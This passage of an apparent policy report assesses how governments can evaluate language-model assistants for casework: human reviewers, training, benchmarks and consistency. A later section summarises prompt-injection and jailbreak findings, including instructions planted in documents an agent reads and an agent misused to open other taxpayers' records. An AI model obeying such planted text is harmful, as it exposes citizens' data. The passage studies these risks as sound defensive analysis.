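The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26 percent faster. The assistant helped them most when they had to find one fact in many pages. For example, errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62 percent. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided. The assistant didn't help them find gaps in the proof of who owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. Both groups found only half of those gaps, although there were just six.

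Because the other group had no assistant, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the quotations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) makes a more direct comparison and reports that retrieved passages and model-written explanations both helped people check answers faster than the full document alone. But the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and detect fewer of the wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document may be better for complex ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions. This makes sense because a model that has misread a ruling can write a convincing explanation of its misreading, while the ruling itself still contains the correct text.

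Links to sources are less useful, because few people open them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12 percent of the time, yet were satisfied with the answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research suggesting that people find an answer more credible merely because it has sources. An unopened link could therefore increase an officer's overreliance on the model. The assistant in Los Angeles put the quotation next to the recommendation, and the students had to record their own decision on each point.

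Neither that experiment nor the Colorado trial required people to open every source before finishing. The benefit of a rule like Gujarat's, which makes tax officers reproduce the paragraph they rely on, is therefore still unmeasured.

A short quotation may be accurate but misleading, for example if it comes from an argument that the judge went on to reject. Checking quotations also doesn't reveal omissions. If the draft in the caterer's case quotes her mileage log correctly but leaves out an invoice that contradicts it, every quotation will pass the check.

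### Training staff to use and check a model

Training can change which tasks people give to a model. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received a chatbot that footnotes its sources, along with training in how to use it and verify its answers. The second received the same chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

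The judges with specific training used the chatbot much more than those with the general course. A larger share of their requests were to improve or summarise text, and a smaller share were open legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. But in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked the chatbot to do substantial judicial work, such as deciding the right outcome or writing an order with little guidance.

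Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise. This is some evidence that the quality of decisions did not fall, but a party who doesn't notice an invented ruling won't appeal because of it. Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether the judges caught false citations.

Encountering an invented case may also make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey in which law students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. But people who check more will also find more fabrications, so the careful checking may have come first. Including a few real examples in staff training would still take little effort.

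### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time to check the model's answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people were most likely to skip independent checks when under mental strain. In the Los Angeles experiment, students without the assistant rejected 73 percent of the requests with the most serious defects, whereas the court had rejected none of the six such requests it handled. The students were new to the work, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case.

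An office is most likely to lose the benefit of a good tool by giving staff too little time to use it. Even with the assistant, the students took about 37 seconds per requirement, or a little over four minutes for all seven, which is slightly more time than court staff have now. If managers assign more cases because the tool is faster, staff may have to accept its recommendations without reading the quotations.

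The reviewer also needs the original material. In the caterer's case, that means her letter, the invoices and the full text of any ruling, preferably on the same screen as the draft. The officials in Colorado had the claim in front of them while they edited. An officer who doesn't read Portuguese also needs a translator for the important sentences. Automatic citation checks can remove invented cases beforehand, so the officer can spend the time checking what the real cases say.

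Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject a draft. The officials in Colorado could delete or rewrite anything, but none of these experiments varied that authority, so the case for it rests mainly on incentives. An officer who has to justify every change to a manager, or whose targets count only finished decisions, has a reason to approve a doubtful draft. But if the office blames officers for the model's mistakes and not for their own mistakes, they will be safer rejecting good drafts.

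An office can test its reviewers by mixing drafts containing known errors with ordinary ones. It should count both how many of the errors they catch and how many correct drafts they wrongly change, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 60 percent, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The office would have to withdraw all the planted drafts before they reached taxpayers, including those the reviewers approved.

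## How failures in government differ from benchmark results

An office that plants errors in its own drafts learns how its staff handle its files. General benchmarks are much broader. MMLU, one of the best known, has 57 sets of questions on subjects such as philosophy, mathematics and US history. Every model gets the same clearly written questions, and its score is the share it answers correctly.

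A tax office also needs to know how bad the worst answers are, who gets them, whether anyone would notice, and what someone with a motive could make the system do. An average can hide all of this. Suppose a chatbot answers 92 percent of English questions correctly but only 60 percent of Portuguese ones, and one question in 20 is in Portuguese. Its overall accuracy is 90.4 percent. If Portuguese accuracy fell to 40 percent, the overall figure would drop by only one percentage point, but the caterer would get more wrong answers than right ones.

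Averaging benchmark results also treats questions as if they arrived at random. If a chatbot fails on 1 percent of possible wordings, ordinary users will rarely encounter the problem, but an attacker who finds one of those wordings can use it every time.

### What a benchmark for government would need

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues derived six criteria from research on public administration and automation, then looked for agent benchmarks that met them. The table applies each criterion to the caterer's file.

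| Criterion | What it requires | In the caterer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Tasks that depend on one another | A mistranslation carries over into the summary |
| Realistic | Real tasks, data and tools, in realistic proportions | Forty pages of mixed papers |
| Specific to the public sector | Work that governments do, or work under the same legal requirements | A decision with reasons she can contest |
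| Performance | A standard measure such as accuracy | Share of files handled correctly |
| Cost | Money or tokens per task | Price of processing her letter |
| Fairness | Results for different groups | Scores for Portuguese and English letters |

The process criterion matters because errors accumulate across steps. A model that works on a case file extracts the text, translates it, summarises it, finds the law and drafts the decision. If each of these five steps goes right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 86 percent of the time. The model would still score 97 percent on a benchmark that tests the steps separately.

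The review covered 1,304 papers (its methods section gives 1,312). A language model sorted them and identified 518 agent benchmarks. Of these, 308 were realistic, 94 of those were also process-based, and only eight of the 94 were specific to the public sector. The eight dealt with courts, climate finance, logistics and security. None reported figures for both cost and fairness, so none met the remaining criteria.

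Some of these counts are rough. Rystrøm and colleagues labelled 54 papers by hand and compared their labels with the model's. Agreement on whether a benchmark was process-based was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model also put fewer papers in the public sector category than the human reviewers did (15 percent against 24 percent), so the true number may be higher than eight. The finding that no benchmark met all six criteria is more reliable. Only one of the 518 benchmarks gave figures for both cost and fairness, so at most one could have met all six, regardless of how the model labelled the other criteria. The main doubt is about fairness, where the human reviewers often disagreed with each other.

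A benchmark could meet all six criteria and still not test prompt injection. Rystrøm and colleagues consider resistance to attack important, but they left robustness out because papers defined it in too many ways.

Some public bodies have started building their own tests. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models for the German public sector. It tested summarization, question answering and topic extraction in German, and also assessed hallucination, energy use, transparency and political values. No model was best at everything, and size alone was a poor predictor of quality. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar project that compares more than 30 models on quality, bias and efficiency for Amsterdam and other Dutch public bodies.

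Dalerci and colleagues point out that translating a benchmark about American civics into German does not make it relevant to German officials. They cite the review as finding that no existing benchmark meets public sector requirements, but the review looked only at agent benchmarks. MÖVE does not test agents, so it does not fill the gap the review found.

### CitizenQuery-UK and its low scores

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), published in February, introduced a test that is much closer to what a citizen might ask. The test, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs drawn from 2,781 gov.uk pages. A language model, Qwen 2.5, wrote both the questions and the reference answers. It imitated the style of online forums and wrote as people of different ages, incomes and levels of education.

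Eleven models then answered from memory, without searching gov.uk. Seven of them got 7,355 questions each, and the other four, all ChatGPT models, got a sample of 500. Another language model split each answer into separate claims and judged whether the reference answer supported them.

Suppose that the reference answer contains 10 facts, and that a chatbot makes 12 claims, 9 of which the reference supports. Precision, the share of its claims with support, is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. Recall compares the supported claims with the number of facts in the reference, which gives 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90. The score combines the two:

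2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

This formula is weak for judging official advice because recall depends on how many supported claims an answer makes rather than how many different facts it covers. If a reference answer about the van contains four facts, including the need for a mileage log, an answer could make four supported claims about the business share of the cost, omit the log, and still get a perfect score. This could happen often, since the models made on average between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference contained facts.

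The models almost never declined to answer. The highest abstention rate was 1.58 percent, and some of that may be error, because the detector wrongly labelled about one in 150 valid answers as an abstention. It also counted replies as abstentions if they corrected a false premise without answering the question. By comparison, GOV.UK Chat left 12 percent of the questions in its scope unanswered.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 when the prompt contained no examples, but the spread of scores is more informative than the averages. The table compares two models' scores with a hypothetical pattern in which 15 percent of answers score zero and the rest score 0.956.

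| | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.956 | 0.810 | 0.329 |
| Invented pattern | 0.956 | 0.813 | 0.341 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.923 | 0.873 | 0.183 |

Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored at least 0.956, so a minority must have scored very low to bring the mean down to 0.810. If, for illustration, 85 percent of answers scored 0.956 and the rest scored zero, the mean would be 0.85 × 0.956 = 0.813 and the standard deviation would be 0.956 × √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.341, both close to the real figures. In a sample of 500, that would be 75 failed answers. Other patterns with many scores near zero would also fit. An office that compared medians would choose ChatGPT 5.2, while one that worried about the worst answers might prefer Claude 4.5 Haiku.

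A score near zero does not prove that an answer was bad, because the reference answers are synthetic and the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model that can make mistakes. All four ChatGPT models had nearly the same standard deviation (0.32 to 0.33), although their releases spanned more than a year. If the low scores reflected gaps in the models' knowledge, the newer models should differ more from the older ones. The 500 questions or the scoring may be part of the cause.

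The judge may also have accepted claims that the reference didn't support. ChatGPT 5.2's median score implies that the reference supported over 90 percent of the claims in a typical answer. That is unlikely for a short reference, because the model made about 14 more claims per answer than the reference had facts.

### Who would notice a wrong answer

The Open Data Institute, the British research organisation that led the project, gives examples of wrong answers with very different consequences. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. If she applied, she would learn of the mistake when she was rejected. Llama 3.1 8B's answer to another question was that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. A parent who believed this might pay for an unnecessary court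 case, and would probably learn the truth only from a lawyer or the court.

The least visible error came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and concerned Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died. The model's answer was that a guardian could claim it only if the child had died. A guardian who believed this would not apply, so the benefits office would have no application to correct, and the guardian might never learn that the money was available.

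A benchmark detects every error because it has an answer key, and it usually gives each question the same weight. In an office, the errors that go unnoticed longest are often those that stop someone from claiming, objecting or appealing. These errors also save the office money, so the office has little financial reason to look for them. A complaint log would probably contain the Scottish grant but not the allowance.

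### Right once or right every time

A citizen normally asks a question once, so it doesn't help them if a model could get it right on another try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer easy questions. Its 544 questions were published in November. In one example, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

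The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when each had to be right on every try and every variant of a question. All five could solve every group of variants when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did so inconsistently.

The researchers selected questions that at least one leading model had answered wrong, so failures on easy, everyday questions should be rarer. Problems with visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. The result therefore applies more to a model that reads a photograph of a garage invoice than to one that answers a typed question.

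Repeated runs can also reveal differences between models that score about the same on a single run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol were so close that the difference could be due to chance. But Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score consistency. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always completes 80 percent of an office's tasks and always fails the other 20 percent, while another has an 80 percent chance of success on every task. Both have an average success rate of 80 percent,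 but their consistency scores are 1 and 0.36. The office could learn which tasks the first agent can't handle and give them to an officer, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, because any task might fail.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, a measure that combined consistency, resistance to disruptions such as reworded instructions, and how well the agents' stated confidence matched their results. Many agents coped well when a tool failed but did worse when someone reworded the instruction. A tax office faces similar changes in wording with every new letter it receives.

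Newer models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before making changes. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues kept these violations out of the overall score because an agent that is safe 99 percent of the time can have an excellent average and still do something disastrous in the other 1 percent. They did not test deliberate attacks.

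The airline results come from only 26 tasks. The original test had 50, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key. A wrong key can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong, even when the question itself looks sound.

### Where different kinds of evidence agree

Incomplete answers were common in several tests that used different models, subjects and ways of marking, so a single flaw in test design is unlikely to explain them all. They accounted for many of GOV.UK Chat's failures and most of the drop from English to Spanish in the study of voting questions. Agents doing legal research also often met most of the criteria for a good answer but missed one. Court rulings contain much less evidence of omissions, probably because a lawyer can look up a false citation but has nothing to look up when a model leaves out an exception.

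The evidence on human review is also consistent, and it suggests that a reviewer's approval is a weak safeguard. The court cases in which reviewers missed invented law might reflect only a few careless people. The California experiment, in which caseworkers often accepted wrong suggestions, used multiple-choice questions and might not apply to real decisions. But each makes up for a weakness in the other, so the two together are stronger evidence than either alone.

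Theory and tests of commercial legal products also both show that retrieval does not eliminate citation errors. The Faiz Enterprise ruling adds an example in which the cited cases were real but irrelevant, though nobody has established whether the officer's tool used retrieval.

### Where the evidence seems to conflict

GOV.UK Chat blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts in its pilots. Attackers in experiments have broken into agents built on leading models, but under very different conditions.

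| | GOV.UK Chat's pilots | Experiments with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Members of the public trying a new service | Researchers, prize-seekers or automated attackers |
| Task | Answering questions from public web pages | Using tools such as email and payments |
| Access | Typing in a chat window | Often planting text in documents that the agent reads |

Other results suggest that each difference matters. Determined internal testers jailbroke an earlier version of GOV.UK Chat. Attacks in the simulated bank worked better when the agent's task already involved personal data. In Gray Swan's first competition, hidden instructions succeeded more often than typed ones.

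The pilots are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would behave if it read the caterer's letter and could open other taxpayers' records. Many of the experiments, however, gave attackers more practice than a letter writer would have.

Charlotin's quarterly count of court cases involving invented citations fell during 2026, but Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than an older version of GPT-4o. These findings can both be true, because lawyers may since have moved to newer models or to products that search a legal database. The court count also has no denominator, so it could fall even if the error rate did not.

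Scores for government chatbots differ partly because researchers mark answers differently. An answer might make ten claims, of which nine match the nine facts in the reference and the tenth gives the wrong deadline. CitizenQuery-UK would score it at about 0.95, but the Government Digital Service would count it as a failure because it marks each answer as a whole. GOV.UK Chat's 90 percent and ChatGPT 5.2's mean of 0.810 are therefore on different scales. GOV.UK Chat was also given the official pages and answered real users' questions, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 answered synthetic questions without those pages.

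### The case for general benchmarks

General benchmarks are inexpensive and quick to repeat. An office can rerun one on the day a supplier changes its model, while a pilot takes weeks and a court ruling may come months after the decision. All the models also get the same questions, so a difference in scores can't come from one model having had easier users, as it could in a comparison of two governments' pilots.

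Stronger models also make fewer errors in much of the work that matters to an office. Leading models now resist planted instructions far better than those of 2025, and the best agents get more legal questions fully right than they did a few months ago. The California caseworkers made fewer mistakes when they saw more accurate suggestions.

A benchmark can help an office rule out weak models. According to Dalerci and colleagues, German agencies often choose a model because of media coverage or because it comes from a German company. A general benchmark would be a better guide than either.

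Benchmarks are less helpful for choosing among the best few models, whose scores are often close. The German results also suggest that the best model for summaries may not be the best for answering questions. Some tasks can't be scored against a fixed answer key. ETHOS points out that two officials may reasonably disagree about whether the same summary is good, because they need it for different purposes. A summary that leaves out the caterer's account of her weekend driving would be adequate for an officer checking a deadline, but not for the officer deciding on the van.

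Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it better at the work. Majithia and colleagues have kept one of CitizenQuery-UK's four datasets private, so developers can't train on it directly. But its reference answers still go out of date when the government changes a rule, and a model that correctly gives the new rule would then lose marks.
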